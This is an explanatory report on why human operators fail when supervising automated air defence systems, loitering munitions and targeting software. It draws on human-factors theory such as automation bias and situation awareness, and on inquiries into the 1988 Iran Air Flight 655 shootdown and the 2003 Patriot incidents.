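# How human operators fail when machines assist decisions to use force, from air defence to loitering munitions

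## What the machine does and what is left to the operator

Air defence systems detect, track and shoot down aircraft and missiles. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) reports that at least 89 armed forces use them. Computers in these systems now do much of what gunners and plotters once did by hand, while a small crew watches the screens and either approves each shot or steps in to stop one. A loitering munition is an expendable uncrewed aircraft that can circle an area, find a target and destroy itself in striking it. Loitering munitions and software that proposes ground targets divide the work between computer and operator in a similar way.

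Crews working with such machines have made grave mistakes. In 1988 a U.S. warship, the USS Vincennes, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, U.S. Patriot missile units destroyed a British Tornado and a U.S. Navy F-18. In 2020 an Iranian air defence unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752. All of these systems had human operators. When a person approves an attack that a machine has prepared, the decision is formally theirs. Whether they are deciding in practice depends on how much of the judging is already done when the request for approval appears on the screen, and on whether they have the time and information to redo any of it.

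### One engagement, step by step

Soldiers call the series of actions that ends in an attack the "detect-to-engage" sequence, or kill chain. Both terms appear in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Patriot is a convenient example because its early manual, the U.S. Army's *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987), is public. The manual describes Patriot as the country's first fully automated, software-driven air defence weapon. A battery in that version has a radar, up to eight launchers and a control station in a truck-mounted shelter. During a battle, only the control station has people in it. Two operators sit at consoles and a third soldier runs the communications. The operators choose between a semi-automatic and an automatic engagement mode.

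The first task is detection, which gun crews did by looking and listening for approaching aircraft. For a team with a shoulder-fired missile, the first step in the U.S. Army manual *FM 44-46* is also for one member to see the target. Patriot's radar searches for targets in both modes, and the operators see a symbol on a display.

The next job is to follow the object. In the Battle of Britain in 1940, headquarters staff filtered the reports from radar stations, plotted them and passed the results to fighter squadrons. Patriot's computer does the plotting itself. For each object detected, it opens a track, which is a record of the object's position, speed, height and assigned identity, and it updates the track in either mode.

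Then someone has to establish what the object is. Gun crews had a crude rule, which *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) summarises as firing on anything that threatened them or the assets in their area. Modern systems use more information. One source is IFF (identification friend or foe), a radio query that friendly aircraft answer with a code. Silence does not prove hostility, because a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder is silent too. The system also compares the object's speed and path with zones that planners have drawn up from the routes of civilian and friendly military flights. In addition, the software produces a track classification, an estimate of whether the object is, say, an aircraft, a cruise missile or an anti-radiation missile (a missile that homes in on radars). The possible identities for a Patriot track run from several grades of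 friend through "unknown" to "hostile".

Patriot has a separate setting for identification, automatic or manual. A crew can therefore keep the decision to fire while the software identifies the target. Operators can add outside information. *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004), a student presentation at MIT, describes them querying the aircraft, calling up the flight history of an unknown track and consulting other sources such as airborne radar. It allows 10 to 60 seconds for this.

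Crews once dealt with threats one after another. When several tracks look hostile, Patriot's computer ranks them by priority, using rules that people programmed beforehand. Operators still choose the target in semi-automatic mode, but the system chooses it in automatic mode.

In the gun era, commanders hardly had to decide which weapon to assign to a target. Batteries put up what Hawley and colleagues describe as a "curtain of steel" and made little effort to coordinate their fire. Guided missiles were too expensive to use that way, so from the 1950s commanders had to choose which unit would fire one missile, or at most two, at each target. Computers were soon helping with this choice. A command system called Missile Minder recommended which unit should engage which threat, and operators could let it issue the commands itself. Patriot moved this kind of logic into the weapon. Bertuccelli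 estimates that selecting a launcher and loading data into the missile takes about 20 seconds.

The two modes differ most at launch. In semi-automatic mode the system fires only if an operator authorises it, whereas in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The countdown and steering are automatic in both modes. The radar guides the missile towards the target. Shortly before impact, the missile begins relaying what its own receiver picks up so the ground computer can send finer corrections.

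An operator can also abort the missile in flight (Hawley, 2017, *Patriot Wars*), a chance to intervene that no gunner had. In U.S. practice, "cease fire" lets missiles already in the air continue, and only "hold fire" tells the crew to stop them, if the equipment allows it.

Bertuccelli's rough figures add up to between 50 and 100 seconds from detection to launch. He gives the flight time of one Iraqi missile, the Al Samoud, as three to four minutes. Most of the crew's thinking time falls within the identification step.

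### Why handing over judgement changes the job most

This sequence mixes sensing tasks (detecting objects), motor tasks (aiming and moving) and cognitive tasks (interpreting and judging). Machines took over motor tasks long before judgement. The Mark 14 gunsight, which the U.S. Navy introduced in the Second World War, corrected the aim for the distance an aircraft would cover before the shell arrived. The gunner still had to find the aircraft, keep it in the sights and choose when to fire. Radar let people detect a raid from farther away, but they still had to interpret what it showed.

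When a machine takes over either kind of task, the operator still has to answer the same main question. An operator who relies on radar instead of their own eyes still has to work out what the dot on the screen is, and usually has better evidence for doing so. Software that classifies and ranks tracks, by contrast, gives the operator a conclusion, so the job becomes checking a judgement rather than making one. Checking requires a picture of the situation that does not come from the same software. Operators used to build that picture, which psychologists call situation awareness, by doing the work themselves.

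The new job is called supervisory control. A person monitors an automated process and steps in when needed, instead of performing the task. Hawley and colleagues take the concept from the engineer Thomas Sheridan, who first worked on it for spaceflight. Signals to a distant craft take minutes or hours, so controllers on the ground cannot steer it in real time. Sheridan proposed giving part of the control to computers on board, which would handle the details while people set the goals.

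On this view, operators in air defence have a different kind of influence, because whoever draws the engagement zones and sets the priority rules shapes every later shot. But they do so before anyone knows which aircraft will appear, and such rules deal badly with an airliner that leaves late or a friendly jet whose transponder has failed. Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, calls Patriot's automatic logic "brittle" because it cannot deal reliably with unusual or ambiguous situations. Operators must handle those themselves, if they have the time and the skill.

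### In the loop and on the loop

An operator is in the loop when the system needs a person's approval before each attack, and on the loop when it attacks unless a person stops it. Patriot's operators are in the loop in its semi-automatic mode and on the loop in its automatic mode. Sheridan also drew up a finer scale with ten levels of automation, from a computer that offers no help to one that ignores the operator. At level five, the computer carries out its suggestion if the operator approves. At level six, it acts unless the operator vetoes the suggestion within a limited time.

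Doing nothing has opposite effects at these neighbouring levels. A distracted operator in the loop may fail to approve fire against an enemy missile, while one on the loop may fail to stop an attack on an airliner.

Writers differ on where "in the loop" ends and "on the loop" begins. On Bode and Watts's five-level scale, an operator who merely approves a target that a program has selected is already on the loop. They argue that when a system works at machine speed, a required approval becomes very like a veto with a time limit, because the operator can do little more than react to the machine's choice. This is a claim about how people behave under pressure, so it can't be settled by reading a wiring diagram or operating manual. It does mean that having a human in the loop is weak evidence that a human made the judgement.

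Hawley recalls a contractor's engineer telling him that the control logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an anti-ballistic-missile system of the early 1970s. Safeguard was meant to intercept nuclear warheads at the edge of space, where a near-autonomous system made sense. Patriot works at lower altitudes, in cluttered airspace where mistaken identity is far more likely, and its automatic mode gives operators few chances to influence an engagement short of stopping it. Hawley and colleagues describe the switch to automatic as "trading" control, as opposed to sharing it between person and computer. Hawley does not conclude that armies should do without such modes. A salvo of ballistic missiles could overwhelm operators who insisted on approving every shot.

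The British campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. It now refers to a proposed standard under which people must have enough understanding, time and power to decide on each use of force. Governments and researchers dispute what the standard requires, but its advocates agree that pressing a "fire" button because a computer indicates a target, without understanding the situation, is not enough.

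### Loitering munitions and software that proposes targets

A loitering munition combines most of the sequence in one aircraft. It flies itself to an area, searches with its own sensors and, in some models, uses image recognition to pick out possible targets. It is also the weapon, so there is no separate launcher to assign. Bode and Watts (2023) list Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh, Syria and Ukraine among the recent conflicts where forces have used these munitions. Operators usually approve the strike, but *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* points out that some models appear able to attack without approval. Whether a person is in the loop may then depend on a setting or on whether the radio link holds, and an outside observer cannot tell from the hardware.

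The Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, a small American munition designed to hunt mobile missile launchers, had no data link to an operator. According to CNAS, it could fly up to 70 miles, search an area of 62 square miles and destroy anything that matched its library of approved targets. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it because leaders feared it would attack the wrong objects as its search grew wider or longer. A data link would have let an operator supervise it, but would have added cost and a new vulnerability.

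Software that proposes ground targets cannot fire a weapon. It is a decision-support system, which gathers, sorts or interprets information and recommends an action, while a person formally decides. In *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, written for the UN's disarmament research institute, Puscas (2022) argues that a system is not autonomous as such if it uses machine learning to find and classify a target but leaves the decision to an operator. It only contains functions with some degree of autonomy. This distinction is sound as a definition, and it affects which weapons a treaty would cover.

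The division of labour in ground targeting is close to that of semi-automatic Patriot. The machine does the detecting and much of the interpreting, and the operator approves or rejects the target. Ground targeting can allow more time for checking, because the limit is set more by commanders than by the speed of an incoming missile. But the check itself is harder. Speed and height are good evidence of whether an object is a missile, while no sensor directly measures whether a man in a house is a combatant.

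### The claim and its rivals

In their study of air defence, Bode and Watts argue that as machines took over more tasks, operators moved from active control to passive supervision, and that the role that remains is both minimal and too complex for anyone to perform well. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* calls the design habit behind this "undisciplined automation": designers automate whatever they can and leave operators to watch the result and override it when it is wrong.

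If this account is right, operators should fail by accepting wrong classifications that other available information would have corrected, a tendency known as automation bias, or by noticing trouble too late to act. These failures should also occur in competent crews with working equipment, and more often where more of the assessment is automated.

Poor training, bad command and equipment failure could also cause the same accidents. Hawley reports that after the 1991 Gulf War the U.S. Army cut both the training and the experience of Patriot crews, and that the remaining training favoured rote drills over critical thinking. Command was also at fault, since the Army taught crews to trust the system without question. Electromagnetic interference produced the false missile track that led to the loss of the F-18, and a supervisor cannot judge a situation correctly from a display that shows a missile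 that is not there.

The stress of war may push crews towards firing regardless of what the machine does. Bertuccelli describes how a Patriot crew might see the stakes: failing to launch could lead to thousands of deaths, while hitting a friendly aircraft would kill fewer than ten people. A crew that sees the stakes this way may fire too readily without deferring to a computer. CNAS attributes the destruction of Flight 655 to overloaded commanders facing aircraft and gunboats at once, and suggests that better automation for combining the data might have prevented it.

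These explanations call for different remedies, from longer courses to more automation, but they are hard to separate. Hawley blames training, command and personnel policy as well as automation, and he sees them as connected because an automated system with a badly trained crew is, in effect, a fully automated system. He is no longer sure what adequate training for this kind of supervision would be. If he is right, training matters mainly because it determines how much harm delegation does. Separating the effects of training and delegation requires evidence in which one varies and the other does not, such as well-trained people checking faulty machine advice, or mistaken shootdowns by crews who had little automation.

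## Why supervising a machine is harder than it looks: the theory

Most of the theory about supervising machines comes from chemical plants and cockpits. Its central text, *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), is about plants where computers handled normal running and people dealt with whatever went wrong. Bainbridge argued that a designer who thinks operators are unreliable will automate as much as possible, leaving the operator with "an arbitrary collection of tasks" that the designer could not work out how to automate. Designers also make mistakes, which the operator then has to find in the machine.

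The operator is usually left to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. Bainbridge argued that both tasks are harder than they appear, and that a very reliable machine can make them even harder.

### Losing the skill to take over

An experienced operator can move an industrial plant to a new setting smoothly and with few adjustments, while a novice overshoots, corrects and overshoots again. This skill depends largely on timing, which fades without practice. An operator who has spent years watching an automatic process may therefore have only a novice's skill when it fails, even though handling the abnormal conditions takes more skill than usual. The operator also cannot easily tell whether a strange reading comes from the fault or from their own clumsy correction.

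In air defence the missile steers itself, so the skill that matters is judgement. Bainbridge thought judgement decays in the same way. People readily recall knowledge they use often, and they learn to use it by acting on it and seeing the result, not from lectures alone. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. Simulators help with rare faults that trainers know about, but not with faults nobody has foreseen. Written procedures also have gaps, and Bainbridge found it ironic that companies trained operators to follow instructions and then relied on them to use their own judgement where the instructions fell short.

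Her last irony is that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person, may need the most spending on training. In practice, such systems tend to get less money for training, as Hawley says happened with Patriot crews after 1991.

### Watching for something that almost never happens

Norman Mackworth, a British psychologist, studied how long people can keep watch for rare signals, a problem that wartime radar had made urgent. Bainbridge concludes from his work and later studies that after about half an hour of watching a display on which very little happens, even highly motivated people miss things.

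Engineers usually respond by adding an alarm. The operator then waits for the alarm, and someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Staging extra computer failures would give operators something to catch, but would also teach them to distrust the computer.

An air defence crew may sit for hours with little to do and then face several tracks at once. Bode and Watts call the first condition underload, when the work is too slight to hold a person's attention, and the second overload, when nobody could do the work competently. Operators need time to adjust from one to the other. People who control a process keep a running mental picture of it, made up of predictions and half-made decisions. Some manual operators came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to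 build that picture. A Patriot crew has far less time than that to identify a track, so a crew that has not been following the airspace has almost no chance to catch up.

Automation can also relieve overload. Bainbridge cites research in which an autopilot improved performance in a busy cockpit simulator, although people did better by hand when they had only one simple thing to control. In another experiment, a computer aid made performance worse because the operators still made every decision themselves and then had to check the computer too. Automation seems to help when the workload is high, which is consistent with the CNAS view that better data handling might have saved Flight 655.

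### Losing the picture, and not knowing how the machine works

The standard definition of situation awareness comes from the engineer Mica Endsley. In *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (1995), she divided it into three levels: perceiving the relevant things, understanding what they mean, and projecting what they will do next. An operator might see that a track is climbing and does not answer IFF, understand that it is probably an airliner with a faulty transponder, and expect it to pass the battery and keep climbing. Endsley treated awareness as separate from the decision that follows, so an operator can understand a situation perfectly and still choose badly, or misread it and choose well by luck.

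Classification software supplies the second level ready-made. The operator reads "hostile" and may never look at the height and speed behind the label. Bainbridge had already suspected that good displays could have this effect. Memory research suggested that people remember information better the more they have to work out its meaning, so a display that requires no thought may leave its user knowing less about the process. This does little harm in routine work, but an operator who has to challenge the label needs the details they had no reason to absorb.

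The operator also needs to understand how the machine works. Bode and Watts argue that air defence crews often lack this understanding, and may be questioning the results of a process they no longer know. Suppose a classifier relies heavily on speed and angle of descent. An operator who knows this will be suspicious when it labels a fast, diving aircraft as a missile. Without that knowledge, the operator can't tell which labels need checking.

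Even with a good model, the operator faces what Bainbridge called an "impossible task". A company installs a computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more factors into account, then asks a person to check its decisions. That person cannot follow the decisions in real time and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. But if human judgement was not good enough for the original task, it is unclear why it should prevail when the person and the computer disagree. For people to check decisions in detail, she wrote, the computer must work at a pace and by methods they can follow, even if that is less efficient.

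In air defence, such a slowdown would lose much of the speed that armies bought the system for. Bainbridge argued that a process that can fail within seconds needs a reliable automatic response, and that nobody should build the process if engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. A plant owner can follow that advice more easily than an army, which can't control the speed of the enemy's missiles.

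### Trusting too much and too little

Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, described four ways people deal with automation. "Use" is an operator's choice to switch it on or off. "Misuse" is relying on it too much, and "disuse" is neglecting it. "Abuse" is when designers and managers automate functions without regard to the effect on people, so that the operator's role becomes a by-product. The "undisciplined automation" that the Armed Forces Journal complained about is essentially abuse, which encourages both misuse and disuse.

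Operators can rely on automation too much or too little, and *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives an example of each error. When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automatic controllers and lost the benefits. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001), a review for the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, also starts from the finding that people often make both errors.

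Automation bias develops when a machine is nearly always right. Checking it is then nearly always wasted effort, so a busy operator checks less. The machine may also give no sign when it is wrong. For example, a mistaken "hostile" symbol looks exactly like a correct one. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously" for this reason. Researchers call it an error of commission when people follow wrong advice despite evidence against it, which in air defence can destroy an airliner. They call it an error of omission when people miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, which can let a missile through.

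Bode and Watts treat automation bias and complacency as the same thing. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, distinguished them, although they traced both to where people direct their attention. A complacent operator monitors the machine too little, typically because other tasks compete for attention. A biased operator gives the machine's advice too much weight, sometimes even after looking at contrary evidence. They concluded that both problems affect experts as well as novices. The distinction matters in practice because a display that puts an aircraft's height next to its label could help an operator who never looked at the height, but would do little for one who saw it and discounted it.

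Operators sometimes rely on automation less when they are busier. Bainbridge quotes a 1972 observation that operators left assignments to the computer when loads were light, and overrode it much more often when loads were heavy. Parasuraman and Riley list trust, workload and risk among the influences on reliance, but say that these interact, and that individuals differ so much that it is hard to predict who will rely on automation and when.

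Under-trust commonly begins with false alarms. Designers who fear missing a real threat set the alarm to go off on weak evidence. If real threats are rare, most alarms are false, and operators learn to ignore them all, including the occasional true one. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect. According to Parasuraman and Riley, it often arises because designers choose the alarm threshold without considering how rare the real event is. Under-trust also has other causes. Bainbridge knew of a plant where operators on the night shift would switch the process to manual unless managers were present. She linked this to the value people place on their own skill.

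An air defence crew that distrusts its machine may fail to shoot at a real missile. The crew may also disregard correct data showing that an aircraft is harmless, so too little trust, like too much, can lead to a wrongful attack. Simply telling crews to trust the machine less would therefore be poor advice.

### Which tasks to automate, and how far

A single scale from manual to automatic is too coarse if the trouble depends on which tasks the machine takes over. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Designers can automate each to a different degree. A crew that is "in the loop" for the launch may still leave most of the analysis to software, as Patriot crews can.

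The three researchers proposed that designers choose the levels of automation by asking first how each would affect workload, situation awareness, complacency and skill, and then how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of its errors would be. They were more willing to accept high automation for gathering and analysing information than for decisions with serious consequences. The advice is sensible but leaves a gap for weapons. Classifying a track counts as analysis, yet once a machine has labelled the track as an incoming missile, the decision to fire is almost made.

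Critics doubt that such models describe real control rooms. Replying to comments by the human-factors researcher David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agreed that models of types and levels of automation may not capture how operators behave in complex systems, and that predictions often fail to match what observers see. They wanted research to move away from constrained, artificial situations. The four functions remain useful for describing a weapon, but they are a weaker basis for predicting how often its crew will err.

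### A worked example: how much protection a human check gives

Suppose a hypothetical air defence system observes 1,000 tracks, 5 hostile and 995 harmless. It flags 99% of the hostile tracks and 1% of the harmless ones, so it raises about 5 true alarms and 10 false ones. The system classifies 99% of tracks correctly, but about two out of three alarms are false because harmless tracks are so much more common.

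An operator now reviews each alarm. The expected number of wrongful attacks is the number of harmless tracks times the machine's false-alarm rate times the share of false alarms the operator accepts. If the operator judges independently and rejects 90% of the false alarms, the expected number is 995 × 0.01 × 0.10, or about 1. If the operator defers to the machine and accepts 80% of them, it rises to 995 × 0.01 × 0.80, or about 8.

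Operators who reject alarms risk rejecting true ones, so the table adds assumptions about how many true alarms each kind of operator rejects. The last column includes the 0.05 hostile tracks that the machine fails to flag.

| Operator | False alarms accepted | True alarms rejected | Wrongful attacks | Hostile tracks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 100% | 0% | 10 | 0.05 |
| Defers to the machine | 80% | 1% | 8 | 0.1 |
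| Checks independently | 10% | 10% | 1 | 0.5 |
| Distrusts the machine | 1% | 40% | 0.1 | 2 |

Compared with the deferential operator, the independent one prevents about seven wrongful attacks and lets through 0.45 more hostile tracks. On these figures, the independent operator is the better choice unless a missed threat is more than about 16 times as bad as a wrongful attack. Commanders who expect a ballistic missile to hit a city may think a missed threat is that much worse. The distrustful operator almost eliminates wrongful attacks but lets two of the five hostile tracks through.

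An operator who worked without a machine and mistook 10% of harmless tracks for hostile ones would attack about 100 of them. Adding the machine would cut that to 1, provided the operator is still wrong on only 10% of the tracks the machine got wrong.

A human check protects as well as the operator's own record suggests only if the operator's errors are independent of the machine's. That condition is hard to meet. An operator who defers to the machine breaks it, because the machine's answer then shapes the operator's. But a fully alert and sceptical operator can break it too. The harmless tracks that fool a machine are likely to be the odd ones, such as an airliner off its usual route with a silent transponder, and these are harder for people to judge as well. The operator and the machine may also depend on the same faulty data. Suppose a machine raises 10 false alarms and the operator would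 normally reject 90% of them, leaving 1 wrongful attack. Now suppose 3 of the 10 come from a sensor error that also corrupts the operator's display, so that the operator accepts all 3. Even if the operator rejects 90% of the other 7, about 3.7 wrongful attacks remain instead of 1. The more often the operator and the machine fail on the same cases, the less the check protects, so a second operator looking at the same screen adds less protection than an independent check would.

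How much a crew should trust the machine also depends on how many tracks are hostile. If 100 of the 1,000 tracks were hostile, as in a large raid, the same machine would raise 99 true alarms and 9 false ones, so about 92% of its alarms would be right. If only one track were hostile, about 9% of its alarms would be right. A crew that learned to trust the alarm in a large raid would be badly prepared for the second situation.

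Designers can reduce false alarms by demanding more evidence before the system flags a track, but then it misses more threats. Bode and Watts describe this trade-off in air defence, where systems look for a broad range of possible targets because a narrow profile could miss a missile that flew a little slower than expected. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* cites earlier work by Sorkin and Woods, who found that a person and an alarm together may outperform the person alone only when false alarms are fairly rare. The table leaves this out because it holds the operator's behaviour fixed, whereas in practice ten false alarms affect how the operator treats the next one.

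### Normal accidents and high-reliability organisations

Shared data and hidden connections are also central to a broader theory of accidents that the sociologist Charles Perrow developed after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that serious accidents are unavoidable in systems with two properties. The first is interactive complexity, which means that small failures can combine in ways that neither designers nor operators foresaw. The second is tight coupling, which means that each step follows the last so quickly that nobody has time to stop the sequence. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they result from the system's structure, even if they are rare.

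Air defence in wartime fits the description well. Bode and Watts report that Patriot used more than 3.5 million lines of code to manage air battles and worked alongside other complex systems. They argue that engineers cannot test every interaction within such a system or between it and its surroundings, so some risk of failure always remains. The short time between detection and launch makes the coupling tight.

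Perrow also saw a conflict over who should be in charge. Complex systems need people on the spot who are free to investigate and improvise, while tightly coupled ones need everyone to carry out fixed responses at once. An organisation that has to do both will do one of them badly. Extra safeguards may not help, since every added alarm or backup is one more part that can interact with the rest.

Researchers at Berkeley replied with examples of dangerous organisations that rarely fail. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) studied flight operations on U.S. aircraft carriers, where young crews with high turnover launch and land jets on a crowded deck. They attributed the good record to constant training, overlapping checks and a flexible chain of command. Even the most junior sailor on deck could halt flight operations if they saw a danger.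 This directly answers Perrow's conflict, because the crews followed strict routines and still shifted authority to whoever saw the problem.

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a study of accidents and close calls involving U.S. nuclear weapons. He had expected the record to favour the optimists but found more support for Perrow. Backup systems had sometimes caused trouble themselves, and organisations with reputations to protect had not always learned from their mistakes.

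The carrier research is encouraging about what training and command can achieve, but carriers are an imperfect comparison for air defence. Deck crews handle real aircraft many times a day and see at once whether they did it right. An air defence crew may never fire at a real target, and if it misidentifies an airliner as hostile in peacetime but does not shoot, it may never learn of the error. Bainbridge's point about practice and feedback applies here. An organisation could try to make up for the missing experience with demanding simulations and honest reviews of near misses. It would also need to let junior operators stop an engagement without fear of punishment, and give them enough time to do so.

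### How often these failures cause wrongful attacks

None of these theories gives the rate at which operators fail, and accident statistics don't supply it either. In *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*, a talk for an aviation audience, Endsley reported that problems with situation awareness were a major causal factor in 88% of the human-error accidents in a review of major airlines from 1989 to 1992. Calculating a risk from that share of accidents would also require knowing how often crews lost awareness and landed safely. The figure is also somewhat circular, since almost any crew that misjudged its position can look, afterwards, as if it had lost situation awareness. Data on design errors are no better. Bainbridge wrote that people who had collected them were reluctant to publish them, because some types of error are more likely to be reported than others and experts may disagree about where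 an error began.

Bainbridge's ideas have lasted. Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012) reviewed her list against three domains of technology in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?* But a mechanism can be real and still account for few deaths. Theories this broad also risk explaining too much, because almost any shootdown will fit one of their explanations. An analyst can blame over-trust if a crew fires wrongly after accepting the machine's label, under-trust if it fires after ignoring a correct display, underload if the shift was quiet, and overload if it was busy.

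The theory is easier to test when it makes specific predictions in advance. If automation bias causes errors, people who receive wrong advice should make the machine's particular mistake more often than people who judge the same case without advice. If the cause is lost situation awareness, investigators should find that the crew had the correcting information available but failed to use it. They can check recorded data and operators' recollections, although a crew that has just killed civilians has strong reasons to blame the machine in its account.

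## Inquiries into Iran Air Flight 655 (1988) and the Patriot shootdowns (2003)

Official inquiries are the best evidence of what these crews knew before they fired. Investigators can question everyone in the control room, examine the equipment and check people's memories against the data the computer recorded. In 1988 the recordings contradicted the first public account, in which Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that the Iranian aircraft was diving at more than 500 miles per hour outside its air corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compares his statements with the inquiry's findings that the airliner was slower, climbing and inside the corridor.

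Inquiries are much weaker evidence of how often crews get such decisions right, because they seldom count the crews who saw a similar track and held their fire. The Pentagon's report on Flight 655 includes a partial count. In the month before the shootdown, U.S. ships in the Gulf challenged aircraft by radio 150 times, and only two of those aircraft were airliners. The report does not indicate how close any of the ships came to firing.

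The investigators also worked for institutions with an interest in the findings. According to Time's *Blaming Men, Not Machines*, Navy leaders had feared for weeks that the inquiry would discredit Aegis, the radar and computer system aboard the USS Vincennes, but the leaked findings blamed its operators. In *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software's role in military accidents, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding counts more than 70 references to the ship's captain in the Pentagon's report and none to RCA, the company that built Aegis. The ship's radio warnings placed it in international waters, but ADST's *USS Vincennes Shoots Down Iran Air Flight 655* (2014), from an American diplomatic history association, puts the pursuit that preceded the shootdown in Iranian waters. The main public findings on the Patriot losses are a six-page British summary and a short digest of a classified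 American report. The recorded times and altitudes deserve more trust than the conclusions about blame.

### Seven minutes aboard USS Vincennes

In July 1988 Iran and Iraq were at war and both were attacking ships in the Persian Gulf, where U.S. warships were escorting tankers. An Iraqi aircraft had hit one of the warships, the USS Stark, by mistake the year before, and the Navy had since told its captains that they did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first. Intelligence reports warned of an Iranian attack around the 4 July holiday. Iran had just moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners shared with the military.

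On the morning of 3 July, Iranian gunboats fired on the Vincennes's helicopter, and the cruiser opened fire on the gunboats at about 10:13 local time. Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai four minutes later, 27 minutes behind schedule. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry, which the U.S. Department of Defense published as *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). The inquiry found that the airliner climbed steadily, stayed inside its 20-mile-wide corridor and sent a civilian IFF code throughout. The altitudes below come from the ship's recordings.

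| Local time | Distance from ship (nautical miles) | Altitude (feet) | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | 47 | Taking off | Radar detects the aircraft |
| 10:18 | 44 | 2,500 | Operators check the track |
| 10:20 | 34 | 6,160 | An operator reports a possible F-14 |
| 10:21 | 29 | 7,000 | The ship announces that it intends to fire at 20 miles |
| 10:22 | 20 | 10,000 | The captain holds fire |
| 10:23 | 14 | 12,000 | Crew members report that the aircraft is descending |
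| 10:24 | 10 | 12,950 | The first missile leaves the ship |
| 10:24 | 8 | 13,500 | The missile hits |

An operator first labelled the track "unknown, assumed enemy". The identification supervisor checked the airline timetable, but the flight was late. He then saw, on a separate indicator, a military IFF code that U.S. intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. Aegis never linked this code to the airliner. Investigators concluded that the supervisor had selected the track as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The indicator does not follow a selected aircraft automatically, so it kept monitoring the area around the airfield. Atmospheric conditions that day could have carried a reply from a military aircraft parked there. The supervisor announced a possible F-14, and another crew member attached that label to the track on the large screens.

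The captain, Will Rogers, learned of the aircraft about three minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire, and he spent much of that time dealing with the gunboats. When one of the ship's two main guns jammed, the ship turned hard at 30 knots to keep the other pointed at the boats, which threw books and loose equipment to the floor of the control room. So many people were using the internal voice channel that the crew had to keep switching to another. When an officer jumped up and called out that the aircraft might be commercial, Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge him.

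Rogers's superior agreed to the plan to fire at 20 miles but told the ship to warn the aircraft first. When the aircraft reached that distance, Rogers waited because the ship had not detected the kind of radar signals a fighter might send.

The airliner's crew never answered the warnings. U.S. ships sent five on a military distress frequency, some addressed to an "Iranian fighter" or an "Iranian F-14", and four on the civilian distress frequency. Investigators thought the pilot was probably too busy with the climb and air traffic control to monitor the civilian frequency. They also accepted that such warnings did not make clear which aircraft the ship was calling. In June a British Airways crew near Dubai had obeyed a U.S. warship's instruction to turn and had a near miss with another airliner. The lack of a reply was therefore weak evidence of hostile intent, but Rogers listed it among his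 reasons for firing.

In the last half-minute, a petty officer responsible for relaying track information repeatedly reported that the aircraft was descending. Aegis showed it climbing the whole time, and his own console should have shown the same. The large screens in front of Rogers could not display altitude. His air-warfare adviser had the correct altitude on his console but did not check it, later saying that he had no reason to doubt people he knew to be reliable. Rogers turned the firing key, and two missiles destroyed the airliner, killing all 290 people on board.

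### Why the crew reported a descent

A Navy medical team suggested that the petty officer had experienced "scenario fulfillment". Once he was sure that an F-14 was attacking, his mind may have rejected data that did not fit. Fogarty's report also describes a simpler possible mistake, in which the petty officer read out only the distances, which were falling as the aircraft approached, and his listeners took them for altitudes.

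Ding argues that later research points to information overload and awkward displays more than to a shared delusion. Aegis showed an aircraft's current altitude but not whether it was rising or falling, so operators had to compare readings from different moments in their heads or on paper. Matt Jaffe, an engineer who worked for RCA in the 1970s and had served on warships off Vietnam, recalls shouting at his boss over the lack of a trend indicator. That is one man's memory, but Crowe's 1988 review recommended that the Navy look into displaying "ascending" or "descending" on the large screens.

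Another possible explanation is a change of track number. The Vincennes first called the airliner track 4474, while a nearby frigate, the USS Sides, had entered it as 4131. In a naval officer Kristen Dotterway's later reconstruction of what may have happened, Aegis matched the two tracks to one aircraft and kept the frigate's number, and 4474 passed to a U.S. Navy aircraft landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. Anyone on the Vincennes who asked for an update on 4474 would then have received data on an aircraft that really was descending.

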